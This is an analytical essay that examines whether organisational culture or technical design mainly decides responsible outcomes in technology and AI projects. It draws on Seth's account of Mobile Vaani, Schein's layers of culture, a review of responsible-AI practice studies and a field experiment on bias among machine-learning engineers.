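# Organisational culture and the responsible design and running of technology and AI projects

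## What does it mean to say that culture decides whether a project is responsible?

Organisational culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine what people in an organisation treat as normal, important or unsayable. The idea became popular with managers in the 1980s, when several best-selling books credited strong cultures with business success. Some researchers now argue that whether a technology project turns out responsibly depends mainly on the organisation behind it, and less on the system's technical design. The computer scientist Aaditeshwar Seth makes a version of this argument in *Ethical Underpinnings in the Design and Management of ICT Projects* (2019), where he traces outcomes to the people on the project team. Others put more weight on technical design, regulation or competition, or treat "culture" as a label for structure and incentives. The disagreement is partly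 about evidence and partly about what people mean by "culture", "responsibly" and above all "mainly".

### Projects and their outcomes

An information and communication technology (ICT) project builds or runs anything from a phone service to an AI model. Seth divides such a project into three stages. The team sets objectives, then designs the system, then manages its deployment by watching how people use it, handling complaints and revising the design to fix problems.

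Aadhaar, the Indian government's biometric identity system, illustrates the stages. Its stated objectives included removing duplicate identities and helping poor people claim welfare. Its designers chose to check people's biometrics against a central system. In deployment, bad internet connections and failed matches prevented some poor people from getting their benefits. According to Seth, those failures did little to change the design.

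Technical design covers the choices built into the system, such as its data, algorithms, defaults, fallbacks and interface. The line between design and management is blurry. Seth counts the offline training of marginalised users as design, while someone else might call it good management. Where a researcher draws the line will shift some of the credit between the two before any data are collected.

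A responsible outcome can mean that the project avoids harm, that it does not wrongly exclude people, that someone corrects its errors, or that it obeys the law. A project can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A benefits system can be lawful and still turn away people who qualify, and an error-prone system may do little lasting damage if a clerk can fix mistakes quickly. Seth describes the government's attitude to Aadhaar as utilitarian, weighing a broad social good against pockets of failure. A critic who counts wrongful exclusions will judge the same system differently.

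The claim that culture decides whether a project is responsible also depends on how "responsible" is defined. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, defines responsible AI as "practices undertaken by humans" that keep to fundamental values, bring benefits and minimise the risk of bad consequences. This suits a review of what organisations do, but if responsibility consists in how people behave, then it depends on people simply because of how it was defined. Testing the claim requires measuring what happened to users and bystanders separately from how conscientious the team was.

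### Culture and its neighbours

Ostroff, Kinicki and Muhammad, in *Organizational Culture and Climate*, cite a count of 54 definitions of organisational culture in the literature between 1960 and 1993. They consider the definition by organisational psychologist Edgar Schein the most comprehensive. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, Schein defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to cope with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough that members think them valid and so teach them to newcomers as the correct way to see things.

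*The Three Levels of Culture* (Schein, 2010) illustrates the process with a young company whose sales fall. A manager says the company must advertise more, and at first colleagues treat this as one person's opinion, which they can dispute. If the company advertises, sales recover and advertising keeps working, people gradually forget that anyone was ever unsure.

Schein sorts culture into three layers, according to how easily an outsider can see them:

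- **Artefacts** are whatever a visitor can see, hear or feel: the offices, the jargon, the rituals, the way people behave. They are easy to observe and hard to interpret.
- **Stated values** (Schein's term is "espoused") are the principles an organisation publishes or tells its staff it follows. They may or may not match conduct. Hewlett-Packard espoused teamwork and consensus under the name "The HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.
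- **Underlying assumptions** are beliefs so settled that members no longer debate them. For Schein these are the essence of culture.

The third layer matters most for technology projects because it governs what people notice and what they feel able to mention. Schein describes a subordinate who knows that his boss's plan will fail but keeps quiet, because it would not occur to him to embarrass a superior. When the plan fails and the boss asks what he would have done instead, he still cannot answer honestly. Assumptions also affect how people interpret evidence. A manager who believes that workers are lazy sees someone sitting still at a desk and concludes that they are loafing, while another manager concludes that they are thinking. Two software teams might similarly read the same complaints and disagree about whether the product is faulty or the users have not read the instructions.

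Schein lists a group's "technology and products" among the artefacts of its culture. If the system is part of the culture, "culture matters more than design" is close to true by definition. The comparison only makes sense if "culture" means the group's assumptions and habits, and the system counts as something separate that they may or may not have shaped.

Ostroff and colleagues report that some critics of Schein's model locate the core of culture in emotionally charged ideologies, while others object that it neglects how the layers affect one another. An organisation may also contain several subcultures, so that the people who build a system and the people who answer its helpline take different things for granted. A single description of a large company's culture may then be an average that does not fit anyone in particular.

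Culture is closely related to climate, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues, in *Organizational Climate and Culture*, define climate as employees' shared perception of the policies and practices around them and of what the organisation rewards, supports and expects. Roughly, climate describes what happens in an organisation, and culture explains why. Researchers almost always measure climate with staff surveys, whereas early students of culture immersed themselves in the organisation. Much of the statistical evidence presented as evidence about culture actually concerns climate.

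Structure is how an organisation divides work, reporting lines and decision rights among people and teams. Incentives are the rewards and penalties for what people do. Dahl's *The Concept of Power* treats power as a relation between people, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Max Weber's older definition, which the website Who Rules America presents alongside Dahl's, stresses getting one's way even against resistance.

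Suppose a tester finds a serious fault a week before launch. Culture is whether it seems normal to her to raise the fault at all. This is different from structure, such as whether she reports to the person who is responsible for the launch date, from incentives, such as whether her bonus depends on that date, and from power, such as whether the product manager can overrule her. It is also different from climate, which is what a survey would measure if most of her colleagues said that deadlines take priority over safety in their organisation.

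In practice, culture is hard to separate from structure and incentives. In the model that Ostroff and colleagues propose, culture feeds into structure and practices, these shape climate, and climate shapes behaviour and results. But they add that research linking culture to practices has not established which causes which. People may stay silent because of a shared assumption, or the assumption may have formed because the company kept sacking people who spoke up. In the second case, structure and incentives mostly explain the silence. The factors can at least be separated in theory. Ruster lists organisational culture as one of four barriers to responsible AI practice, and staff's power to act as another.

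### Three readings of "mainly"

The weakest version is the *contribution* reading, on which culture is one of the causes of responsible outcomes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause as a condition without which the event would not have happened when it did, other conditions being fixed. When a light comes on, the switch, wiring, power supply and bulb are all causes in this sense. Cases where the design stayed the same but a difference in culture changed the outcome would be enough to support the contribution reading. A convincing account of one disaster might be sufficient. But this reading gives culture no special role, since a bad sensor can be a cause of the same disaster.

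On the *comparison* reading, culture explains more of the difference between good and bad outcomes than technical design does. Most people will take "mainly" to mean this. This claim needs far more evidence, from many projects that vary in both culture and design, with separate measures of each and a single measure of outcome. Even a very detailed case study cannot supply this, because it covers one culture and usually one design.

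On the *priority* reading, culture comes first because it decides which design the team chooses. Seth leans this way when he writes that algorithms only codify objectives, and that the objectives come from the team's values. His own example is Mobile Vaani, a voice-based community media service in rural India. Its team felt responsible for diversity of viewpoints, so it built a recommendation algorithm to protect that diversity, even if users were somewhat less satisfied. Evidence for this reading would need to show that the culture was in place before the design choice, and that organisations with similar budgets, laws and technical options chose differently because their cultures differed.

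I would not let the priority reading settle the matter alone, even where it is true.

Culture can come first in a chain of causes without having the most influence on the outcome. A regulator who can require a safe design may prevent the harm without changing the culture. Culture also has causes, and Ostroff and colleagues list the founder's values, the industry, national culture and strategy among them. If the earliest cause were always the decisive one, the founder or the market would matter more than culture. The order can also be reversed, because Seth observes that basic design faults become harder to fix as a platform grows, which leaves later teams working within earlier choices, whatever their values.

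### A worked example

The invented figures below give the share of projects that seriously harm someone, for each combination of design and culture. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) recommends setting out separate and joint effects side by side like this when causes may depend on each other.

| | Poor culture | Good culture | Effect of culture |
|---|---|---|---|
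| Poor design | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Good design | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Effect of design | 10 points | 6 points | |

Culture has a larger effect than design here. An organisation with both problems would gain 12 percentage points by fixing its culture and 10 by fixing its design. One with neither problem would lose 8 points if its culture deteriorated and 6 if its design did.

However, the effect of each factor depends on the other. When the design is already good, good culture removes fewer points of harm (8 rather than 12) but a larger share of the harm that remains (80% rather than 60%). Whether good design makes culture less important therefore depends on whether one measures the reduction in points or as a percentage.

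One also cannot divide the blame into shares. Among projects with poor design and poor culture, a better culture would prevent 12 of every 20 harms, or 60%, and a better design would prevent 10, or 50%, which adds up to 110%. Rothman and Greenland work through a similar example with invented cancer rates, in which smoking accounts for 75% of cases among people who both smoke and drink, and alcohol for 67%. The shares overlap because some cases need both causes. A finding that culture lay behind 60% of failures would therefore not leave 40% for design. Lewontin (2006) uses bricklaying to make this point in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics. If two men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by volume.

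The ranking also depends on which designs are compared. Suppose the poor design were replaced by a worse one that harmed people in 32% of projects under poor culture and 20% under good culture. Good culture would still reduce the share of projects that harm people by 12 or 8 percentage points, depending on the design, but good design would now reduce it by 22 or 18 points, depending on the culture.

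The ranking of culture and design can reverse even if all four original rates stay the same. Researchers often measure a cause's importance by its share of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the harm rates from their mean. If the four kinds of project are equally common, culture accounts for about 60% of the variance, design for 38%, and their interaction for the small remainder. If nine in ten organisations have a good culture and designs still split evenly, culture's share falls to 46% and design's rises to 52%. Lewontin's main complaint about such figures is that they describe the particular population sampled, not how the causes work in general.

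Rothman and Greenland illustrate the same point with yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in chickens that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while one who feeds different kinds of corn to a single susceptible strain will think it comes from the diet. Likewise, a study of many agencies using one product can find only organisational differences, and a trial of many products inside one agency can find only technical ones.

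On the priority reading, culture may also affect how often organisations choose each design. Say that organisations with a good culture choose the good design 80% of the time, and those with a poor culture 30%. Their overall harm rates are then 3.2% and 17%, a gap of 13.8 points. If the poor-culture organisations kept their present designs, a better culture would lower their harm rate by 10.8 points. The other 3 points come from choosing better designs, and a study that holds design constant will miss them. Ignoring culture leads to a larger error. With equal numbers of both sorts of organisation, an analyst who compares good designs with poor ones will find a gap of about 13 points and credit all of it to design, although in this example better design never lowers the harm rate by more than 10 points.

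## How does the argument run from project teams to outcomes?

Seth begins with failures that nobody planned. He doesn't set out his argument as a numbered proof, but one can reconstruct it in four steps:

1. However carefully a team designs an ICT project, deployment brings problems that the design did not foresee.
2. People on the team have to notice these problems and decide what to do about them.
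3. Their decisions follow the values they actually work by.
4. The outcome therefore depends on the team, and on whatever shapes its values and its capacity to act on them.

This is a much stronger claim than that good design isn't enough. A regulator might make the decision instead of the team, or an indifferent team might do the right thing because it is profitable. Seth's main evidence that values matter comes from a service he helped to build and run.

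### What went wrong at Mobile Vaani

Gram Vaani, an Indian social enterprise that Seth co-founded, launched Mobile Vaani in rural Jharkhand in 2012. A user rings a number and hangs up, and an automated system calls back, so the user pays nothing. The user then presses keys to hear messages or record one, and moderators check each recording before publishing it. The founders expected villagers to share local knowledge and press officials to fix public services. In *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019), a companion to his main essay, Seth writes that they "were wrong" to assume social development would follow in this way.

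Most men in the villages had access to a phone but had never used an automated menu, and many women had no phone of their own. Gram Vaani tried paying users to train other users. Some claimed to have trained people whose numbers they had got from phone shops and spam databases. The company then recruited volunteers from the keenest early users and gave them a small stipend to demonstrate the service in villages.

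Many volunteers soon left because they had hoped to earn more. Gram Vaani responded by splitting its statewide services into district chapters, each with a volunteer club that met monthly and elected a coordinator. It paid part of the money to each club, based on the club's number of active users, and part to individuals for good contributions. Seth reports that almost nobody left after that.

*The Limits of Design in Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2020) describes subtler problems. Some early volunteers came from human rights groups and cared so much about governance that they discouraged people from recording folk songs and poetry. Others spoke on behalf of less educated users instead of letting them record their own messages. Class conflict broke out in one club after it elected a lower-class coordinator. The team learned of such problems partly through users' complaints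 on the service or during field visits. It selected and trained volunteers more rigorously and recruited from a wider range of classes and castes.

These episodes are good evidence that deployment brings surprises that people have to deal with. No one writing a specification would have anticipated volunteers who disapproved of folk songs, and someone had to decide whether their disapproval mattered.

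They are weaker evidence that the team's values determined the response. Seth argues that a small team in constant contact could easily pass on what it saw, but that only its commitment to inclusion, respect and mentoring turned those observations into changes. But most of the changes also suited the business. A phone service has no audience if people can't use the menu, and a company that keeps losing volunteers has to keep replacing them. A team that cared only about growth might have done much the same.

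Decisions in which values and money conflict are more revealing. *The Elusive Model of Technology, Media, Social Development, and Financial Sustainability* (2019), Seth's history of Gram Vaani, describes one. Local news attracted users quickly and cheaply, but they were mostly better-off young men living near towns. Women and poorer families cost more to reach and needed more help. Gram Vaani, a for-profit company, had raised about $600,000 from investors and hoped to support itself through advertising, so it had good reason to settle for the young men.

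It kept its focus on poor communities, as one would expect if values guided its decisions. But it survived on philanthropic grants, and Seth says donors' interest in marginalised people helped it keep that focus. The grants mostly paid for work on subjects such as health, gender rights and financial literacy. This left the team hardly any time for Mobile Vaani's work on local governance, which was one of the main reasons the founders had started. By Seth's account, the team still wanted to do the governance work, so its values guided what it did only as far as funding allowed.

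Women's access is a harder case for his argument. Most volunteers were men, who found it difficult to approach women. Gram Vaani set up an all-women club, but the volunteers could not travel freely and the club's audience stayed small. It reached many more women through women's self-help groups, which meet regularly to keep their joint accounts. But the groups of very poor women met irregularly because their members were busy working or had migrated for work. The team cared about inclusion, noticed the gap and tried several remedies, but the gap remained.

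Seth also cites a survey of several hundred users. In it, 84% said volunteers gave them strong support in solving problems, and 64% felt more able to take up local governance problems themselves. Gram Vaani ran the survey through its own phone system, so it was unlikely to reach people who had given up on the service or never managed to use it.

### Values in the team or values in the artefact

Seth treats objectives, design and deployment management as three layers, each resting on the one before. The design layer covers the user interface, the data and algorithms, and what he calls system design, meaning how the project changes relations among the people and organisations around it. In his account, all three layers rest on a single "ethical system", the set of values the team uses to make choices and deal with the unexpected.

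Seth's 2020 paper describes a mobile-money company whose less experienced customers are losing money to fraudsters. Some teams want to run workshops for customers, some want software to detect fraud, and some would leave customers to learn for themselves. Seth thinks a shared commitment to equality, fairness or human rights would help them decide. It would probably rule out doing nothing. But fairness could justify either workshops or software, and the company might well choose between them on cost.

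An analyst can also use the framework to check whether a project is consistent. They work out which values its objectives, design and handling of complaints each imply, and look for mismatches. At Mobile Vaani, for example, the voice service and in-person training fit the aim of including people who read poorly.

A consistent project may still be a bad one. A team could set out to monitor dissidents, design its software for that purpose and manage it diligently. Seth does not insist on a particular ethical theory here, and says a team might follow utilitarian or Kantian principles. The framework can therefore expose hypocrisy, but identifying harm requires a further standard.

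Seth contrasts his approach with value-sensitive design, in which designers settle on a set of core values, often by consulting users, and build them into the technology. He complains that the published examples mostly end in features that ignore context, such as privacy protections, consent procedures or a fixed definition of fairness. These features may work as intended and still do nothing about a volunteer who trains only his friends. Seth worries that they give teams a false sense of safety. In his framework, the people running the project hold the values and can apply them to problems nobody foresaw, changing the design if necessary.

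Relying on people also has risks, because staff leave and those who remain may give in to pressure. A privacy protection built into the software keeps working until someone removes it. Seth accepts that a team's values can shift with its members and political surroundings. He treats value-sensitive design as a useful first step that teams should follow with careful management.

Users could also make more of the decisions. In participatory design they help to shape the technology, and in action research a community and researchers keep revising a project together. Seth considers both too slow for most companies under pressure to grow, which leaves the responsibility with managers. Gram Vaani did not fully adopt either method. The companion essay describes Mobile Vaani as "almost" an action-research project, but according to the 2020 paper, the team made most decisions without consulting users.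 The team's values therefore matter more at Mobile Vaani than they would in a project where users helped make the decisions.

### Facebook as the contrasting case

Seth presents Facebook as a company where feedback failed. He suggests, based on news reports about misinformation, that staff did not spot misuse in time, did not report it, or gave it too low a priority. He infers that the teams did not feel responsible enough for providing a safe space. Facebook also reviewed posts centrally under one set of community standards, which he takes as a sign that it distrusted its users, despite its stated aim to "give people the power to build community". Reddit, by contrast, gives the volunteers who run its communities tools and guidance for managing them.

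The Facebook case is much weaker evidence than the story of Mobile Vaani. Seth knew what his colleagues at Mobile Vaani wanted because he worked with them. He infers Facebook's values from the company's conduct and then uses those values to explain the conduct. By that method, every failure proves that some value was missing. Central review might equally reflect cost, legal demands or the difficulty of policing billions of users. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher would need evidence of what the teams valued before the failures, perhaps from internal messages, budget requests or interviews.

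Seth's criticism of Facebook also changed in degree. In the main essay he wrote that Facebook had made no effort to give community managers features for keeping their groups in order. By 2020 he complained that its moderation features were "very coarse".

Trusting users did not consistently lead to good outcomes on the other platforms he mentions either. Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, gave them a lot of control, and a few of them manipulated it for political ends. WhatsApp users create and run their own groups, yet Seth criticises the company for doing little about misuse and notes that encryption makes the groups almost impossible to manage. He praises Reddit and the technology forum Slashdot for planning their architecture in advance. This credits their technical design, and he offers no evidence about the founders to show that their values led to it.

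The good behaviour of Mobile Vaani's users also has a technical explanation. Objectionable content accounts for only about 0.5% of the recordings that moderators reject, and most of the rest are rejected for poor recording quality. Seth attributes this to a habit of respectful use that the team established from the start. But people have little reason to record abuse if a moderator will delete it before other users hear it, and this would be true whatever values the moderators' employer held.

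### Four influences on a team

If outcomes depend on teams, it matters what makes a team act well. According to Seth, four things shape team members' ability and inclination to act responsibly: team structure, the clarity of the organisation's mandate, political ideology, and power. Ability here means having the knowledge, time, tools and authority to act, and inclination means wanting to act and thinking of it as part of the job.

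Seth gives the most detail on team structure. When Gram Vaani was small, moderators who noticed poor recordings from a particular volunteer would soon tell the field staff, who then coached that volunteer. As the service grew, the company set up separate teams for content, moderation, field work and engineering. Each team became better at its own work but told the others less. The company eventually noticed this and introduced regular calls and meetings so that the teams could share what they had once picked up in conversation.

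The teams also came to feel differently about users. Field staff felt responsible for helping the people they met whose calls had dropped in the middle of a recording. The engineers, and increasingly the moderators, had little direct contact with users and seemed to Seth to lose empathy for them. As evidence, he says the engineers became slower to develop help features and the moderators made fewer calls to coach people on their recordings.

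A footnote in the companion essay gives a simpler reason for the end of the coaching calls. The number of users had grown and Gram Vaani could no longer afford the calls, so it replaced them with an automated call that played recorded tips whenever moderators rejected a message. Seth concedes in the main essay that tight resources and competing priorities played a part, but he still thinks the separation of teams explains why staff so rarely discussed users' difficulties across the company. This is plausible, since a shortage of money explains why a company refuses a request but not why nobody makes one. But he gives no record of what staff asked for, and because growth, outside investment and specialisation all arrived at about the same time, his account cannot show which of them caused the problem.

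**Clarity of mandate.** With a clear mandate, people know what should take priority when teams disagree. At Gram Vaani, people across the company recognised that users needed training, and this eventually changed what several teams worked on. Seth describes other companies that deliberately keep the mandate vague. They tell engineers that their work is changing the world, and isolate them from the business staff who are more likely to know when the product is violating users' rights. These engineers may be willing to act but not know that anything is wrong.

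**Political ideology.** Seth's example is the gig economy. He cites research suggesting that white-collar workers are less opposed to inequality than blue-collar workers and less inclined to join unions. He then says that Uber's nudges to keep drivers on the road and its very demanding incentive targets are "clearly" the result of a political gulf between drivers and the people who design and manage the platform. The evidence doesn't justify "clearly". Uber makes money when drivers keep driving, so designers with different politics might have built the same features if given the same instructions. Testing the claim would require knowing the designers' politics and whether designers with other views made different choices in similar jobs. Seth sees a similar gulf between Aadhaar's architects and its poorer users.

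Hierarchies can suppress the views of junior staff or weaker teams. Seth recounts press reports that a handful of Facebook employees set up their own taskforce on misinformation when the leadership's mandate fell short. He takes this as a reason to give employees a formal voice, such as seats on the board. The story also shows that a few people can sometimes act well despite their organisation, which is in tension with the idea that the organisation determines the outcome.

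Seth calls all four influences "organizational culture", using the term more broadly than usual to include structure and power. The broader definition makes his conclusion easier to defend, because almost anything inside the organisation supports it, but it also makes it harder to know what to fix. If Gram Vaani's difficulties came mainly from splitting up its teams, a regular meeting might help more than a discussion of values.

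### Power-based equality

Seth wants teams to share the standard of power-based equality. He defines power as the ability to keep influencing one's surroundings according to one's will. A project meets the standard if it avoids creating or reinforcing unequal power among the people it affects, and ideally it also reduces existing inequalities.

The companion essay illustrates the idea with a pilot in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Village shopkeepers who distributed subsidised food would claim that the government had sent less than the full quota, then sell the rest privately. The pilot sent villagers a text message whenever a delivery reached the shop. Customers now knew enough to challenge the shopkeepers, even though the shopkeepers were no more honest than before.

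Seth proposes examining a project by mapping its actors, the resources each holds, their activities and the rules that govern those activities. The analyst then looks for three warning signs: power concentrated in a few actors, resources unequally shared, and powerful actors whom nobody can check. In the food example, the resource the villagers lacked was information, and their new ability to object acts as the check. The method makes hidden dependencies easier to see, but Seth does not test whether projects that do well on it cause less harm.

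Power-based equality is also a political commitment that many conscientious teams would not share. A utilitarian might accept a central authority with great power over users if it prevented enough fraud. A team of utilitarians could communicate well, respect one another and apply their principles consistently, but Seth would still judge their project a failure.

### How much the argument establishes

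Seth says that most of his arguments about teams come from more than a decade at Gram Vaani. This gives him details that an outsider would probably miss, such as the fake training claims. He is also a co-founder explaining his own company's successes and failures. He doesn't compare Gram Vaani with a similar service run by a different sort of team, or with a period in which its own values changed while its size and funding stayed the same.

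Seth is also inconsistent about how far the argument extends. In the main essay he applies it to ICT projects in general, but in the companion essay he warns that it may not easily apply beyond platforms where users share content with each other. *A New Paradigm to Accommodate Ethical Foundations in the Design and Management* (2019) reworks the main essay for digital platforms only, with the same four influences and nearly the same conclusion.

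He also doesn't keep to one boundary between design and management. The main essay counts training users as design, but the 2020 paper uses it to show that design alone is not enough. Much of his evidence for good management could therefore count as evidence for good design.

The argument's biggest leap is in the summary of the main essay. Seth writes that culture and values have "influenced a lot" in ICT projects that look purely technical, and two sentences later that responsible outcomes "ultimately" depend on culture. The Mobile Vaani story supports the first statement, at least if culture includes team structure. Seth adds no evidence before making the second, which suggests that culture comes before everything else, or even that nothing can make up for a bad culture.

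The middle sentence is more useful, because it makes a claim about organisations: those with a strong culture of communication and respect for staff and users are likely to run projects more responsibly. Researchers could test this by comparing organisations, as long as they did not treat good outcomes for users as proof of respect. The 2020 paper makes an even more modest claim, that managing a deployment matters as much as designing the system. Seth adds that the need for such management is not a new insight.

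### Where the culture comes from

Seth's book *Technology and (Dis)Empowerment* (2022) emphasises forces outside the organisation much more than the main essay does. In an essay that summarises the book, he writes that companies' pursuit of profit and the state's pursuit of social control "permeate organizational culture". He says this happens through the separation of roles, "moral buffers" that distance staff from the consequences of their work, and rewards for technologists who raise profits instead of avoiding harm. The main essay presents the separation of teams at Gram Vaani largely as a side effect of growth, although it also notes that companies have historically used separate reporting lines to hinder unions.

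If the market and the state produce the culture, new laws or different funding might do more good than appeals to values. Gram Vaani's reliance on donors also suggests this.

Seth draws a different conclusion, for reasons he gave in the companion essay. He doubts that governments will regulate firmly, because they benefit from their ties to large technology companies, and he is not sure that regulation can keep pace with the technology. He also expects little from competition, because most widely used platforms are near-monopolies.

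In a 2022 article for ICTworks, a website about technology and development, he defines technologists as designers, scientists, engineers, product and project managers, and students training for these jobs. He wants them to act collectively inside their organisations, spend more time with users, and use intellectual property rights to restrict their inventions to socially useful purposes. Tim Unwin, a geographer who wrote the book's foreword, calls its stance "profoundly normative" and counts 178 uses of the word "should". The book is better read as a programme for technologists than as evidence that such a programme would work.

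Market and state pressures shape technologists too, which is a difficulty for the argument. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oslo, Seth says that designers and managers can handle the complexities of deployment if they have the "right inclination", and he blames the neglect of this responsibility on both engineering education and the wider political economy. But if the economy produces the wrong inclinations, Seth has to explain why some technologists will resist it. Drawing on Marx's humanism, he believes that technologists, like other workers, want their labour to be of real use to people, and that they hold a strong enough position to insist on it.

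His historical example is the Lucas Plan of 1976. Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that was considering layoffs, drew up a plan to use the company's technology for socially useful products, including vehicles for disabled people and portable life-support systems. They visited hospitals and old-age homes, researched the market and built some of the products. The workers had the skills and wanted to do the work, but the decision was the company's, and it rejected the plan.

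## Do team members lack the skill to act responsibly, or the will?

The Lucas workers had both the skill and the will, but with most technology staff it is harder to tell. If an engineer launches a system without checking whether it works as well for women as for men, she may not know how to check, may not have time, or may not care. The first two are problems of ability and the third is a problem of will. The remedy depends on the cause, since a course on fairness testing won't help an engineer whose manager has given her two days before launch, nor will a talk about values help one who can't interpret the test results.

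Seth discusses both, but mostly from his experience at one company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems commercially.

### What practitioners tell researchers

The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature is therefore good evidence of what practitioners complain about, but much weaker evidence of what causes the problems. Someone who tested a model badly has more reason to tell an interviewer that her employer gave her no time than that she found the testing dull.

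The participants are also mostly Western, though it's hard to say what share. Deng and colleagues report in one passage that 130 of the 161 papers (about 81%) included people from the United States, and in another that 38% did, without explaining the difference. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues also left out studies that covered only public-sector developers, so their findings may not apply to a government project like Aadhaar.

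Team members have become more aware of concerns such as fairness and explainability. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of these as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. More recent participants usually recognise these concerns even if responsible AI isn't their job. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so the apparent change could partly reflect who agreed to take part. But in one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

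The work has also become more professional. Early studies describe developers who came across bias by chance or discussed it informally with colleagues. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established testing procedures and specialist jobs, and some now have performance targets that include documentation.

However, of the 161 papers, more than 120 report that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge, often including those whose job is responsible AI. More than 120 also report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, so at least 81 papers must report both. The literature therefore doesn't support a neat division between organisations that lack skill and organisations that lack will. The counts also don't show how common either problem is, because a paper in which a few people complain counts as much as one in which everybody does.

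### Knowing how to use the tools

Fairness toolkits are software that tests whether a model treats groups differently. They have made testing easier, but users still have to know what the numbers mean.

Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which people who wanted to use the toolkits did not understand how measures of fairness differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. A model approves 54 of those men, 36 of those women and nobody else. The model is perfectly fair by a measure called equal opportunity, because it approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. Another measure, disparate impact, compares overall approval rates, which are 54% for men and 36% for women, so the model approves women only two-thirds as often as men.

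Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. In the loan example, a team could report equal opportunity and leave out disparate impact without asking which measure suited the decision.

In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because a model can pick up much of the same information from occupation or gaps in employment. Deleting the column can also make the bias harder to find, since the team needs to know who the women are to check how the model treats them.

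Interpretability tools estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's prediction. Kaur and others found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. A team can therefore believe it has an explanation when, without the chart, it would have known it had none. For example, a chart might show that a disease model relies heavily on which hospital a patient attended. A data scientist might assume this is because some hospitals treat sicker patients, when in fact the hospital code has leaked the diagnosis into the data.

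Deng and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limited knowledge. That is probably right for the deleted column, but I am less sure it explains the choice of fairness measures. A team under pressure to launch has a reason to stop at the first measure that gives a good result, even if it understands the alternatives. One could test this by explaining the measures to such teams and seeing whether they still report only the favourable ones.

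Some team members can also have knowledge that doesn't reach the colleagues who need it. Engineers often struggle to explain the results of a fairness audit to designers and managers, while colleagues trained in law or ethics struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. Generative AI has widened these gaps. A tester can compare a loan model's yes-or-no answers across groups, but a chatbot can write almost anything about almost anyone, so practitioners struggle even to define a fair output.

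### Testing engineers with good and bad data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) separates some of these explanations through a 2019 field experiment with about 400 engineers. Most were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers the researchers hired online.

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths ability from the sort of biographical details found on a job application. The data came from an international survey in which adults had sat a standardised test, so the researchers knew the right answers. The engineers then ran their programs on 20,000 new people. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

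| Condition | Training data | Help given |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder about possible bias |
| Guidance | Biased | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting biased samples |

In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If a sample leaves out most high-scoring women, a program trained on it will tend to underrate women. One way to correct this is to give more weight to under-represented records. If the sample included only a quarter of the high-scoring women, each of their records could count four times.

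The researchers also varied the incentives within each condition. They randomly set a higher or lower accuracy threshold for students to pass, and gave larger or smaller amounts of extra credit for doing better. To test for discrimination directly, they ran the programs on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. They quantified only one part of this result, attributing a third of the benefit of better data to the engineers' own effort. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to the incentives. The researchers think they worked harder because each additional hour achieved more.

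The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by making them less scattered. It did little to reduce the tendency to err in one direction, which was the problem it warned about. Perhaps the engineers took more care in general but didn't know how to correct a biased sample.

The guidance should have filled that gap, and engineers who understood it did reduce bias. But most did not understand it, and the group that received it wrote worse programs than the group that received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the guidance may already have been better programmers, so their success doesn't prove that everyone would benefit from understanding it.

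The experiment provided little evidence that programs are biased because their programmers are. The researchers found no sign that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. Diversity did help when predictions were combined, because two men's errors tended to be similar. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore gave better results than averaging two men's.

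If two programs make equally large errors, and *r* is the correlation between those errors, then averaging their predictions reduces the error variance to (1 + *r*)/2 of its original level. With a correlation of 0.8, 90% of the variance remains, but with no correlation only half does. A mixed team can therefore do better than a uniform one even if its members are no less biased.

### What the experiment leaves open

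The results favour data over disposition as an explanation, but the task made disposition less important than it often is at work. The researchers scored every program on a representative population, so even an engineer who cared only about a better grade or bonus had good reason to correct the bias. Nobody had to delay a launch or annoy a client to be fair.

The engineers also had no say over the data. In a company, someone decides whether to buy a cheap dataset or spend months collecting a better one, and that person's values or budget may be why the data are biased. Gender, ethnicity and an implicit-bias test are also poor measures of whether somebody wants to act responsibly, so the finding that they made no difference doesn't rule out an effect of conscientiousness.

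Cowgill and Dell'Acqua planned to include 200 professional freelancers but recruited 60, so the results mostly describe people near the start of their careers. The bootcamp participants had an average of 1.2 years of work experience. The researchers registered the trial 17 days after its listed start date, but before the autumn round.

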